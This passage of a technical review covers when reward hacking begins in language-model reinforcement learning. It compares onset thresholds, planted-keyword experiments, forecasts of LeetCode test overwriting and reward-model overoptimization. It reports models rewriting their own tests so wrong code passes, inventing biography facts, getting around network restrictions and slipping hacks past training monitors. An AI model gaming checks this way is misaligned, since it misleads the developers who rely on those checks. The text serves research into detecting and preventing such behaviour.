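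Even where the start of hacking coincides with the change in misalignment, the 2% marker gives no early warning, because its lead time is zero. The warning has to come from an earlier change, such as a rise in the hacking rate from 0.1% to 1%, in an audit large enough to measure it.

### Choosing a checkpoint to return to

Anthropic made a decision of this kind in a real training run when it rolled back Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had carried over its habit of writing notes to "the reviewer" from environments whose prompts did include a reviewer. Anthropic has not disclosed how it identified the checkpoint it went back to, or how rare the behaviour had to be to count as not yet learned.

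A checkpoint just below a 2% marker would be a poor place to restart training. The model would already hack in nearly one episode in 50, and if the loophole stayed open, training would soon increase that rate again. In the simple model above, going back to a rate of 0.1% would mean discarding another 4.3 doubling times of training. Even that would only delay the hacking unless the developers also repaired the environments, as Anthropic did.

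The 2% rule is also hard to apply to the behaviours in this case. Calling the exit function is a yes-or-no event, but adding too many caveats to an answer is a matter of degree. Someone has to decide how many are too many before anyone can measure a rate.

In a run with many environments, the hack rate across all episodes can hide a loophole in one of them. If one environment supplies 1% of the episodes, the model could hack it every time and the overall rate could still be below 2%. MacDiarmid and colleagues largely avoided this by training on environments with known loopholes. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the ordinary training run. It found specific exploits, such as getting around network restrictions to download data that shortcut the task, in well under 1% of episodes. Measuring the hack rate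 separately for each environment would reveal a problem earlier.

Missed hacks distort a prevalence marker less than a first-instance marker, provided that the monitor catches a steady share of them. If it catches half, the measured rate reaches 2% when the true rate is 4%, so the marker is recorded about one doubling time late. A type of hack that the monitor never recognises gets no recorded onset date. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on a varied set of realistic hacks, the monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them a severe issue. The misses included hacks that complete only the part of a task that will be graded, and one in which the model states a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepts it.

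A warning must also leave time for people to act. Anthropic reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer. By spring 2026 its staff were also building environments faster than its systems could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration.

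## A planted keyword: Prime Intellect's small-model runs

A prevalence marker such as Anthropic's 2% rule depends on how researchers label hacks and where they set the threshold. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that hosts training runs for outside developers, planted a hack that a simple program can detect without error, so any disagreement about the onset date comes from the threshold.

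### One word as the hack

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. One of their prompts asks for a short text on the benefits of exercise and lists nine requirements that a program can check. For example, the text must have exactly five sentences of 8 to 15 words each, contain no commas and use the word "energy" at least twice. The visible reward $v$ is normally the average result of these checks. The hidden reward $h$ is 1 if the text contains a chosen word, such as "silver", and 0 if it doesn't. The model trains on a mixture of the two,

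$$R = (1-w)\,v + w\,h$$

where $w$ is the weight of the hidden reward. The prompt never mentions the word. But a text that happens to contain "silver" scores higher than an equally good text without it, so training makes the word more common. The hack rate is the share of texts that contain it.

This hack is easier than most. The model only has to add a word, and a text can contain "silver" and still pass every check, whereas writing a program that rewrites its own tests takes several correct steps and replaces the real work. The number of training steps in these runs is therefore a poor guide to larger runs, but the relation between thresholds is easier to see here than in a run with uncertain labels.

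### How the starting rate moves the date

To find out whether rare hacks are safe, Prime Intellect used a prompt that asked for a story about an ancient forest and set no other requirements. They rewarded a different word in each run and recorded when half of the stories contained it. Other researchers use the same threshold for much larger runs.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Step at which the share reached 50% |
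|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | not reached (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that no rate is low enough to make a hack safe, and that rare hacks only take longer to emerge. The "Tuesday" run ended at 47.7%, so it is censored under a 50% marker but would have an onset date under a 45% marker.

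The starting rates for the rarest words are rough. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, which is five batches of 128. If that was the sample, "Tuesday" appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. One story in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%, so it's unclear which of the three words was rarest.

### The distance between two thresholds

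The simple model applied above to Anthropic's 2% marker, in which the odds of hacking double every $d$ steps, is a logistic curve. It is easier to use with log-odds, $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 0 at 50% and negative below that. On this curve they grow by the same amount, $k = \ln 2 / d$, at every step, so the number of steps between two thresholds $p$ and $q$ is

$$t_q - t_p = \frac{\operatorname{logit} q - \operatorname{logit} p}{k}$$

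where $t_p$ and $t_q$ are the steps at which the rate reaches $p$ and $q$.

Suppose the hack rate rises from 1% to 50% in 20 steps. The logit of 1% is −4.60, so $k$ is 4.60/20, or about 0.23. The logit of 2% is −3.89, so the rate reaches 2% about 17 steps before it reaches 50%. The logit of 25% is −1.10, so it reaches 25% about 5 steps before 50%. An alarm 10 steps before the 50% mark has a lead time of +10 steps under a 50% rule, +5 under a 25% rule and −7 under a 2% rule. If the rate climbed at a quarter of that speed, the distances between thresholds would be four times as long.

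The example is close to Prime Intellect's runs with "silver", in which the rate typically rose from near zero to about 50% over roughly 20 steps. In the forest stories, $k$ was similar for two of the words, at 0.23 for "midnight", which started at 1.56% and took 18 steps, and 0.22 for "forgotten".

### The slow search at very low rates

With $k$ at 0.23, the logistic curve predicts that "ocean" would reach 50% at step 23, "copper" at step 25 and "Tuesday" at step 28. The first two actually took almost twice as long, and "Tuesday" more than three times as long. Prime Intellect attributes the delay to an early "search" phase that dominates when the starting rate is below about 1%.

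The batch size of 128 stories explains much of this. At a rate of 0.16%, "Tuesday" appears about once in five steps, and a step where no story contains the word can't reinforce it directly. The log-odds therefore grow slowly at first, whereas the logistic curve assumes they grow at full speed from the start.

Reflection, a company that trains language models, describes a model with this property in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A behaviour that appears in few rollouts gets a small total push under GRPO. If $\pi$ is the rate of the behaviour and $L$ its log-odds, then

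$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $g$ is the selective advantage of the behaviour, the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds that of the alternatives in the same group. The constant $\kappa\eta$ describes how fast the training recipe learns, and Reflection fits it once on a completed run. Solving the equation for the time between two rates gives

$$t_q - t_p = \frac{F(q)-F(p)}{2\kappa\eta g}, \qquad F(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\pi} - \frac{1}{\pi} + 2\operatorname{logit}\pi$$

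At low rates the term $1/\pi$ dominates, so halving the starting rate roughly doubles the wait. The next table compares the two models' predictions with the observed steps to 50%, with each model's speed set so that "midnight" takes 18 steps.

| Word | Logistic curve | Beam equation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Midnight | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 23 | 56 | 44 |
| Copper | 25 | 83 | 45 |
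| Tuesday | 28 | 165 | over 100 |

The results for the rare words fall between the two predictions. Some of the mismatch may come from uncertainty in the starting rates, and some from the words themselves, since "Tuesday" doesn't fit well in a forest story.

The choice of growth model also changes the distance between thresholds. If the hack rate again takes 20 steps to go from 1% to 50%, it reaches 2% about 10 steps before it reaches 50% under the Beam equation, compared with 17 steps before under the logistic curve. Under the Beam equation, it reaches 25% only one step before 50%. Unless researchers have measured the hack rate throughout the climb, they can only approximate how much lead time a signal would gain or lose under another threshold.

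Chance matters more during the search phase than later, because a few lucky rollouts can start the climb early. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small models playing puzzle games in which the right move after repeated failures is to switch to a tool the model rarely tries. Near the boundary, almost every run learned to switch either everywhere or nowhere. The best predictor of whether a run would learn was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch, calculated from the model before training. A run had an even chance of learning to switch with about 35 such groups, a 10% chance with 10, and a 90% chance with 80.

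When the switch was too rare, training made it even rarer because the familiar tool kept earning reward. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that each was unlikely to learn in the original amount of training. This agrees with Prime Intellect's view that rare behaviours are slow to emerge, though a run may end before they do. At its starting rate, "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times in 100 steps, so a second run might have given a very different onset date or none.

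### A fixed level or a rise above the start

"Whisper" reached the 50% mark before training began, because a story about an ancient forest often contains the word anyway. A 2% marker would date the onset for "forgotten" to step 0 as well. "Midnight" started at 1.56%, so a batch of 128 stories has about a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2% before the model has learned anything.

Researchers can avoid this by measuring the rise from the starting rate $p_0$. Lyu and colleagues used an absolute rise of five percentage points, which had to hold for two evaluations in a row. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a study of small models that learn to fool a judge of maths answers, uses the share of the remaining room that the model has covered:

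$$h = \frac{p - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

In that study, $p$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $p_0$ is that share before training. If the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at step 0, $h$ starts at 0 and reaches 50% when the judge accepts 60%.

The logistic curve with $k$ at 0.23 gives the following onset dates for the three most common words.

| Word | Above 2% | 50% or more | Five points above the start | Half of the remaining room |
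|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | step 1 | step 18 | step 6 | step 18 |
| Forgotten | step 0 | step 11 | step 2 | step 11 |
| Whisper | step 0 | step 0 | step 2 | step 3 |

For rare words, requiring a rise of half the remaining room is almost the same as requiring a fixed rate of 50%. For "whisper", it means requiring a rate of 92%. The five-point rule gives earlier dates, but it is vulnerable to noise when the starting rate is neither very low nor very high. With 128 stories, the measured rate of "whisper" varies by about 3.3 percentage points either way from one batch to the next. A five-point rise is therefore only about one and a half times the ordinary fluctuation for "whisper", compared with more than four times for "midnight".

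A fixed level suits questions about how much of the model's output is affected, whether or not training caused it. A rise above the start suits questions about what training added, but it can give a late date, or none, for a model that hacked heavily from the beginning. If a model cheats in 90% of its answers before reinforcement learning, its cheating is a problem for users even if the rate never rises further.

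### The stated task also moves the date

With the word fixed as "silver", the researchers varied how the nine checks counted towards the visible reward.

| Visible reward | Its course during training | Step at which "silver" reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All checks must pass | stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
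| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

Under GRPO, a reward that is the same for every answer in a group has no effect on training. If every answer passes the visible checks, or every answer fails them, only "silver" separates high scores from low ones. If some answers pass more checks than others, the visible reward accounts for part of the training update. This lowers $g$ in the Beam equation, because the bonus for "silver" is smaller relative to the spread of rewards in the group.

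The order of the dates fits this account, since hacking came earliest in the three runs with a flat visible reward. The evidence is limited, because the researchers give only one date per setting and no spread between repeated runs. The two settings with an improving visible reward also began hacking 19 steps apart, and the earlier of them began only 7 steps after the last of the runs with a flat visible reward.

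Adding a requirement can also make hacking start earlier. When the researchers banned the letter "v", which appears in "silver", the model hacked more. The ban made the visible reward harder to improve, and once that reward levelled off, the model could gain only from the hidden reward.

Instructions against the hack also made it start earlier. Hacking took off at step 64 without a system message and at step 41 with one that told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. In a larger model with 3 billion parameters, it took off at step 66 without the message and at step 53 with it. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely despite the "do not". If so, the message should make the model use the word more often even before training, which a measurement at step 0 could test.

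### Reward variance as a warning signal

The researchers also tracked how much the hidden reward varied among answers to the same prompt. In every run that learned to hack, this variance peaked within two steps of takeoff, the step at which the rate of "silver" passed 50% and stayed above it. When the variance peaked, the rate of "silver" was between 34% and 58%.

For a reward that is either 0 or 1, this follows from the definition of variance. If a share $p$ of the answers earns 1, the mean is $p$ and the variance is

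$$p\,(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p\,(1-p)$$

which is largest at 50%. The curve is flat near the top. At a rate of 34%, the variance is already 90% of its maximum, so ordinary noise can move the observed peak by a few steps.

The variance peak is therefore another way of finding the 50% mark. As an alarm, it has a lead time near zero against a 50% marker and, in the worked example, about −17 steps against a 2% marker. In practice the alarm would come slightly later, because nobody can recognise a peak until the variance starts to fall.

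An alarm could fire earlier if it used a variance threshold, but each value of the variance on the way up corresponds to one hack rate. A threshold of 0.05, for instance, corresponds to a rate of 5.3%, so the alarm would fire about 13 steps before the 50% marker and 4 steps after the 2% marker. Anyone who can compute the variance of the hidden reward already knows which answers contain the word and could set the alarm on the rate directly.

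Developers of an ordinary run see only the total reward. If the planted word adds $w$ to an answer's reward and appears in a fraction $p$ of answers, it adds $w^2p(1-p)$ to the variance of the total, ignoring any correlation with the visible score. When the hack rate $p$ is 2%, this added variance is 8% of its maximum, which occurs at 50%, and differences in how well the answers do the real task can easily hide it.

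The variance within groups also matches the 50% mark less closely when prompts differ. If the model always hacks on half of its prompts and never on the others, the overall hack rate is 50%, but the variance within each group is zero. In a run where the hack spreads from one kind of prompt to another, the variance can stay low throughout.

### Dating the pressure instead of the rate

These signals are limited because they measure how common the hack is, not the training pressure that changes its frequency. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published on 3 December 2026 with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a model's traits, including misaligned ones, more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that developers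 can identify which pressures are responsible and address the cause.

A separate paper shows how to calculate such a pressure. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For each answer, they divide its probability after a training step by its probability before, which gives a weight $\omega$. If a trait depends only on the text, the change in its average level equals the covariance between this weight and the trait. For a hack that is either present or absent, the covariance simplifies to

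$$\Delta p = p\,(1-p)\,(\omega_{\text{hack}} - \omega_{\text{other}})$$

where the two weights are averages over hacked and other answers. The variance $p(1-p)$ appears again, but now apart from the difference in weights, which measures the pressure. In terms of log-odds, the change in one step is

$$\Delta \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{\omega_{\text{hack}}}{\omega_{\text{other}}}$$

This is the $k$ of the logistic curve, measured at a single step, so researchers can follow how it changes during the run.

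To test the method, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in the prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. The model learned to follow nearly every suggestion, including wrong ones, when the suggestions were right at least half the time, but not when they were right 25% of the time or less. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it brings no extra reward. The change predicted from the weights differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 at the end of training.

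Untargeted changes also occurred in the forest stories. Rewarding "Tuesday" raised the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points, although "iron" earned no reward. This was apparently because the model moved towards a kind of adventure story in which both words fit. An auditor who didn't know the rewarded word might notice such a shift. But rewarding "copper" had very little effect on how often the other words appeared, so an auditor who saw no shift could not rule out a hack.

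With a pressure marker, onset would be the first step at which training reliably favours hacked answers over others. On a logistic curve the pressure is constant, so onset for both "midnight" and "forgotten" would be step 0, when training on the flawed reward began. The marker would be more informative where the pressure changes during the run, for example when a model has nearly mastered the visible task and "silver" becomes the easiest way to gain reward.

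Measuring pressure is hardest when the hack is rare. A batch with no hacked answers gives no value for $\omega_{\text{hack}}$, and at the starting rate of "Tuesday", about four batches in five would have none. Calculating the weights also requires the model from after each update, and Soubki and colleagues describe their method as accounting for changes that have already happened, which is different from forecasting.

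Reflection's selective advantage $g$ is closer to a forecast, because it depends on the rewards and can be estimated at step 0 from a few dozen scored groups. With one constant fitted on a single run, the *Beam* equation predicted whether unwanted habits, such as needless formatting, would grow or shrink under different reward functions. To estimate $g$ for a hack the model has not yet produced, an auditor would have to write examples by hand and score them, which requires knowing about the exploit.

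If we dated onset by pressure, every signal based on behaviour would have a shorter lead time. If the pressure in the worked example is constant from step 0, when the hack rate is 1%, an alarm set at 2% fires at about step 3. That is 17 steps before the 50% marker but 3 steps after the pressure marker.

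## Half of all rollouts: test overwriting in LeetCode training

In Prime Intellect's runs, the label depended only on whether a text contained "silver", so only the threshold was debatable. Coding hacks are harder to label. A model that can replace its own tests may write rigged tests that its wrong program passes, rigged tests that its program still fails, or rigged tests alongside a working program. Deng and colleagues counted all of these as hacks in their SimHack experiments of October 2026. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) counted only rigged tests that let a wrong program pass. Both groups trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters. They also used different rules to date onset, so the same run could have two onset dates many steps apart.

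### The loophole and its labels

The problems come from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The prompt gives a problem and states that a function called run_tests(), which it doesn't show, will evaluate the solution. If the model writes its own run_tests(), its version replaces the real one. A program earns a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 if it passes the hidden test suite, the model's own tests, or both. The two studies each use 992 medium and hard problems, and a typical training step covers 16 of them with 16 rollouts each.

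Deng and colleagues call the model's tests harmful if they accept a placeholder program that returns 0, reject a known correct solution, or check strictly less than the hidden suite. They count three kinds of output as hacks:

- The program fails the hidden suite but passes the model's own tests.
- The program fails the hidden suite and the model's tests are harmful, even if the attempt earns nothing.
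- The program passes the hidden suite but the model's tests are harmful. They count this because the tests show an intent to hack even though the solution works.

Onset, written $t_{50}$, is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts (128 of 256) are hacks, so a single noisy step can set it. If the true hack rate is 45%, about 6% of steps will reach 128 hacks by chance, and more will if rollouts on the same problem tend to have the same outcome.

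In their second environment, a rollout earns full reward by passing the examples in the prompt. The label is stricter here, and a rollout counts as a hack only if it passes every example and none of the other tests in the hidden suite. This separates memorised answers from imperfect but honest programs, but it also misses some shortcuts. One LeetCode problem asks for the fewest copy and paste operations needed to turn one letter into $n$ letters. Deng and colleagues show a rollout that returns 0 when $n$ is 1 and $n$ otherwise, which they describe as a harmful shortcut. That answer is right whenever $n$ is prime, so a single new prime among the hidden tests would change the rollout's label from "hack" to "other". Leaving out such programs will tend to give a later $t_{50}$ than counting every program that passes the examples but fails at least one other test.

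### How SimHack forecasts the date

Deng and colleagues wanted to predict $t_{50}$ for a training recipe without running it. They collected 325 runs that covered 33 recipes and more than 19.3 million rollouts. The runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours. Only 120 of them used Qwen3-4B, and the other 205 used a smaller version with 0.6 billion parameters.

For each problem, SimHack tracks the probabilities that the next rollout will be correct, a hack or something else. It does not use the model's weights.

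1. Estimate the starting probabilities by sampling the untrained model 1,024 times on every problem.
2. Pick the problems for the next step in the order that the recipe prescribes.
3. Draw 16 outcomes for each of these problems at random, using its current probabilities.
4. Score each outcome relative to the others on the same problem, as GRPO does.
5. Use these scores to shift the probabilities of every problem, including those outside the batch.
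6. Go back to step 2 until the run ends, and record when hacks first made up half of a batch.

Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a distribution of onset dates.

Most of the work happens in the fifth step. For each problem, SimHack tracks how far training has moved the log-odds of a hack against "other", and of a correct answer against "other". Suppose that the untrained model hacks a problem 1% of the time, solves it 20% of the time and fails honestly the remaining 79%. The log-odds of a hack against an honest failure are then $\ln(0.01/0.79)$, or −4.37. If training adds 4.37 to this number and leaves the other alone, hacks become as common as honest failures, and the hack rate on that problem is 44%. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, the update is

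$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \rho_t\,(A_t\,\Delta_t + b_t)$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the total shift so far and $\rho_t$ follows the learning rate. $A_t$ strengthens or weakens shifts that have already happened, and $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on the scored outcomes in the batch, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on another. Learning a separate effect for every pair among 992 problems would take nearly a million values. SimHack instead learns two short lists of numbers for each problem, one for how strongly it influences others and one for how strongly others influence it.

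Deng and colleagues fitted these numbers to ten runs of the small model, all with the same recipe. They then made predictions for eight recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model. These recipes differed in problem order, number of rollouts and learning rate. The simulator can't handle problems or forecast exploits that were absent from the reference runs, and it can't forecast exploits that no detector can label.

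### How accurate the forecasts are

Each of the eight recipes had ten real runs. The researchers repeatedly split each recipe's runs in half and tried to predict the onset dates in one half, either from SimHack or from the other half.

| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Penalty for misjudging the 20th percentile | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

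A developer who wants a run length that is safe four times out of five needs the 20th percentile, and the score penalizes an estimate that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. On this measure SimHack was barely better than five real runs, and it was worse on three of the eight recipes.

SimHack's advantage on the median is also probably partly due to luck with these particular runs. The median of the five target runs is itself noisy. If the five runs used for the forecast are equally noisy, even a forecaster who knew a recipe's true median would have an average error about 0.7 times that of the five-run forecast, or roughly 17%. SimHack's error was lower, at 11.3%.

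For one of the eight recipes, which uses a learning rate less than half the usual one, both methods have an error of exactly zero at the median and at the 20th percentile. Deng and colleagues don't explain the zeros, but with random sampling, it is more likely that none of the ten runs reached 50% than that all ten reached it at the same step. The researchers record the last step as the onset of any run that never crosses the threshold, so all ten runs would then have the same onset, as would most of the simulated ones. If this explanation is right, SimHack correctly forecast that hacking would stay below half, but this recipe is no evidence of how precisely it can date an onset. Over the other seven recipes, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, against 26.9% for five real runs.

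SimHack takes much less compute than real runs. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while five real runs for each of eight recipes would take almost 2,000. This comparison leaves out the sampling before training, which requires about a million rollouts from the larger model (1,024 for each of 992 problems), as many as 20 training runs of 200 steps would generate. The researchers need to sample only once for each starting model.

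### Choosing a safer order of problems

The simulator takes little enough compute to compare many orderings of the same problems. Deng and colleagues designed several orderings by hand to delay hacking, then used the four that SimHack rated best in real training, alongside four standard ones: random, hack-prone problems first, hack-prone problems last, and easy problems first. The chosen four delayed $t_{50}$ by 96.6% on average, so hacking took over after nearly twice as many steps. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before onset, a relative increase of 4.7%.

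Real runs of the eight orderings confirmed that SimHack can rank them, with a rank correlation of 0.79. It's less clear how much the simulator contributed to the delay. None of the hand-made designs ruled out in simulation were among the eight, so the researchers' own ideas about what delays hacking might have worked nearly as well without it.

The common practice of putting easy problems first made hacking start earlier than many other orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this concentrates hard problems late in training, when few honest answers succeed and can compete with a hack.

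### Why a higher starting rate can mean a later onset

The same competition may explain why, in Deng and colleagues' runs, a model that hacked more before training could take much longer to reach 50%. In Prime Intellect's forest stories, the more common words took over sooner, but the model, prompt and bonus size were the same in every run.

Suppose that model A hacks in 5% of rollouts and solves 60% of problems honestly, that model B hacks in 2% and solves 3%, and that all their programs compile. When model A hacks, most of the other answers in the group also earn full reward, so the hack's reward is only slightly above average. When model B hacks, the hack is usually the only success in its group. With 16 rollouts per problem, the average push towards hacking (the share of hacks times their advantage, as in the discussion of GRPO above) is about 0.035 for model A and 0.062 for model B.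 Training therefore pushes model B towards hacking almost twice as hard, even though it starts out hacking less than half as often.

Experiments by Wu and Tang, whose models could also overwrite their tests, support this account. Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10 out of 256. The lower the limit, the sooner successful hacking took over in both models.

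Onset also depends on other parts of the training recipe, even when the starting model is the same. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per problem can make hacking start earlier, because rare hacks have more chances to appear. At a hack rate of 0.1%, the chance that a step contains at least one hack is 23% with 256 rollouts and 64% with 1,024.

### When hacks outnumber correct answers

Wong and colleagues use a rule from their earlier post, *Steering RL Training* (2025), under which hacking has begun when a training step contains more hacks than correct answers. In a batch of 256 rollouts with 60 hacks, 50 correct answers and 146 honest failures, hacking has begun by this rule but not by $t_{50}$, because the hack rate is only 23%. If the odds of hacking double every five steps, the rate will reach 50% eight or nine steps later. An alarm raised three steps after this batch has a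 lead time of −3 steps under Wong and colleagues' rule and about +5 under $t_{50}$.

This rule has a moving threshold. Let $h$ be the hack rate and $c$ the share of the remaining answers that are correct. Hacks outnumber correct answers when $h > c\,(1-h)$, which is the same as

$$\frac{h}{1-h} > c$$

The odds of hacking therefore have to exceed the model's honest success rate, $c$. At $t_{50}$, the odds are 1. If they double every $d$ steps, the 50% mark comes $d\log_2(1/c)$ steps after the threshold. Wong and colleagues report that models solved about 35% of problems when hacking broke out, which puts the threshold at a hack rate of 26% and the 50% mark one and a half doubling times later.

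A model that solves more problems has to hack more to meet the rule's threshold. On easier problems, which the untrained model solved 49% of the time instead of 20%, hacking appeared about 70 steps later. If onset was dated by this rule, part of that delay comes from the higher threshold, because the odds of hacking have to double another 1.3 times to reach 0.49 instead of 0.20. In the post, the model hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of answers before training, and it discovered the loophole in about 80 to 100 steps. At a steady pace, that is roughly one doubling every ten steps, so the higher threshold would account for only about 13 of the 70 steps. The easier problems did slow the hacking down. They also prevented it in some runs, as only 60% of runs on the easy set hacked, compared with all of those on the hard set. Doubling the length of the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps hardly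 changed the result.

The later paper also counts a model as hacking when its share of correct answers falls below half of the untrained model's, which Wong and colleagues put at about 6%. This second condition is meant for runs that collapse into useless output, such as a program that only prints a greeting. Wong and colleagues saw this in 12 of their 670 runs and class it as hacking because it usually followed a penalty they had added to the reward. One of the 12 runs had no loophole. It collapsed into very long answers after the researchers began to reward programs for each test they passed, but the condition would still give it an onset date. Checking the condition at only one step can also produce false positives, because an honest model may solve few of 16 unusually hard problems.

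### Counting attempts

The two studies sort the same outputs differently.

| Program | Tests written by the model | Deng and colleagues | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Rigged, and the program passes them | Hack | Hack |
| Wrong | Rigged, but the program fails them | Hack | Attempted hack |
| Works | Rigged | Hack | Correct, with an attempted hack |
| Works | None | Correct | Correct |
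| Wrong | None | Other | Incorrect |

If both studies used the same labels, the rule that compares hacks with correct answers would give an onset no later than $t_{50}$, unless a batch split exactly in half between the two. With each study's own labels, the onset can come later. Suppose a batch contains 40 successful hacks, 60 failed hacking attempts, 35 working programs with rigged tests, 45 honest solutions and 76 honest failures. Deng and colleagues would count 135 hacks, or 53% of the batch, and record an onset. Wong and colleagues would count 40 hacks against at least 45 correct answers and record none.

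The size of the shift depends on how common attempts are while hacking is growing. If there is one failed attempt or rigged working program for every two successful hacks, the broader label reaches 50% when successful hacks are at 33%. On a logistic curve, that is one doubling time before successful hacks reach 50%. In *Steering RL Training*, attempts rose alongside successful hacks, so the two labels would probably reach 50% within a modest number of steps of each other. Wu and Tang's models tried to overwrite the tests from the first step and failed, which would make the gap much larger.

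After training, the model in the post hacked successfully on 79% of test problems and wrote its own test function alongside a correct solution on another 14%. In some runs, responses of the second kind became rarer towards the end as the model stopped solving the problems. Until then, they count as correct answers under a strict label, although the model has already learned to replace its tests.

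Wong and colleagues found evidence that attempted hacks influence later hacking. In ten runs, they used perfect labels to remove every successful hack from the training updates, but hacking still broke out in four. Failed attempts and working programs with replaced tests had stayed in the updates and become more common, and successful hacks increased along with them. Tracking only the strict hack rate in such a run would miss the early part of this process.

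The broader label can also count innocent code as harmful. Programmers often add a few example checks to their code, but Deng and colleagues' definition treats any test function as harmful if it checks strictly less than the hidden suite. The prompt mentions run_tests() by name, which a model might read as a request to write it. The very low rate before training suggests that this misunderstanding was rare at the start. It is less certain that every later case is an attempt to cheat, and a label that includes innocent cases will give an onset date that is too early.

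### The first hack and the breakout

If 0.09% of rollouts contain a hack or an attempt at the start of training, an auditor who read every rollout would probably find one within ten steps, so the 80 to 100 steps reported in the post can't be the time to the first one. An alarm at step 40 would come 40 to 60 steps before the loophole takes hold, but probably more than 30 steps after the first hack or attempt.

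The distinction also affects how researchers judge a change to the training recipe. Wong and colleagues compared their usual reward, which requires a program to pass every test, with one that gives partial credit for each test passed. With partial credit, the breakout came slightly later, although the difference was not statistically significant. The first hack came no later, so a first-instance marker would show no delay. The time between the first hack and the breakout grew because the first 50 hacks had smaller advantages when other answers could earn part of the reward.

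### Hacks without a correct answer to compare

Wong and colleagues' rule needs a count of correct answers, and some tasks don't have one. In their biography environment, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person and earns reward for the number of facts, the share of them that a reference text supports, and the quality of the writing. The loophole is that the number of facts gets double weight, so the model learns to invent them. Over training, the number of checkable claims per biography rose from about four or five to about 14, while the share with support fell from 23% to 11%.

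Wong and colleagues call a biography a hack if it scores above 0.70 for detail, which takes at least 11 claims, and fewer than 20% of its claims are supported. A biography with 10 claims is therefore not a hack, even if only one is supported. In this environment, hacking grows gradually as the biographies fill up with invented dates and places, so the researchers report the hack rate after training instead of classing each run as hacking or not. They do the same for a medical chat environment, where the untrained model already agreed with some patients' wrong guesses about their illness.

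A performance marker would not have helped with the biographies, because performance rose from 0.96 to 1.46 while the model learned to make things up. Wong and colleagues measure performance there as the total score with the ordinary weight on detail.

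## The point where gold reward stops rising: reward-model overoptimization

A divergence marker needs a gold reward whose weaknesses differ from the proxy's, and the biography runs lacked one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses an outside benchmark as the gold reward and treats a falling benchmark score alongside a rising proxy reward as the sign of hacking. This test follows experiments that OpenAI researchers published in 2022.

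### A large reward model in place of human judges

Reward models, which predict the answers people will prefer, are a common source of proxy reward. Measuring how long a model can train against such a proxy before its answers get worse would require new human judgements at many points in many runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model to avoid this expense. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then trained a language model against the small reward models and scored its answers with the large one.

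The small model's score is the proxy reward, and the large model's score is the gold reward. Gold reward rose with proxy reward at first, then levelled off and fell while proxy reward kept climbing. The researchers call this overoptimization.

Drawing several answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward produced the same pattern without any training. One question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer chosen from 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The answer chosen from 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34.

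### The fitted curve and its peak

To compare runs, Gao and colleagues measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the answers that the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the trained model than under the starting model. They set $d$ to the square root of this divergence and found that gold reward under reinforcement learning fits

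$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

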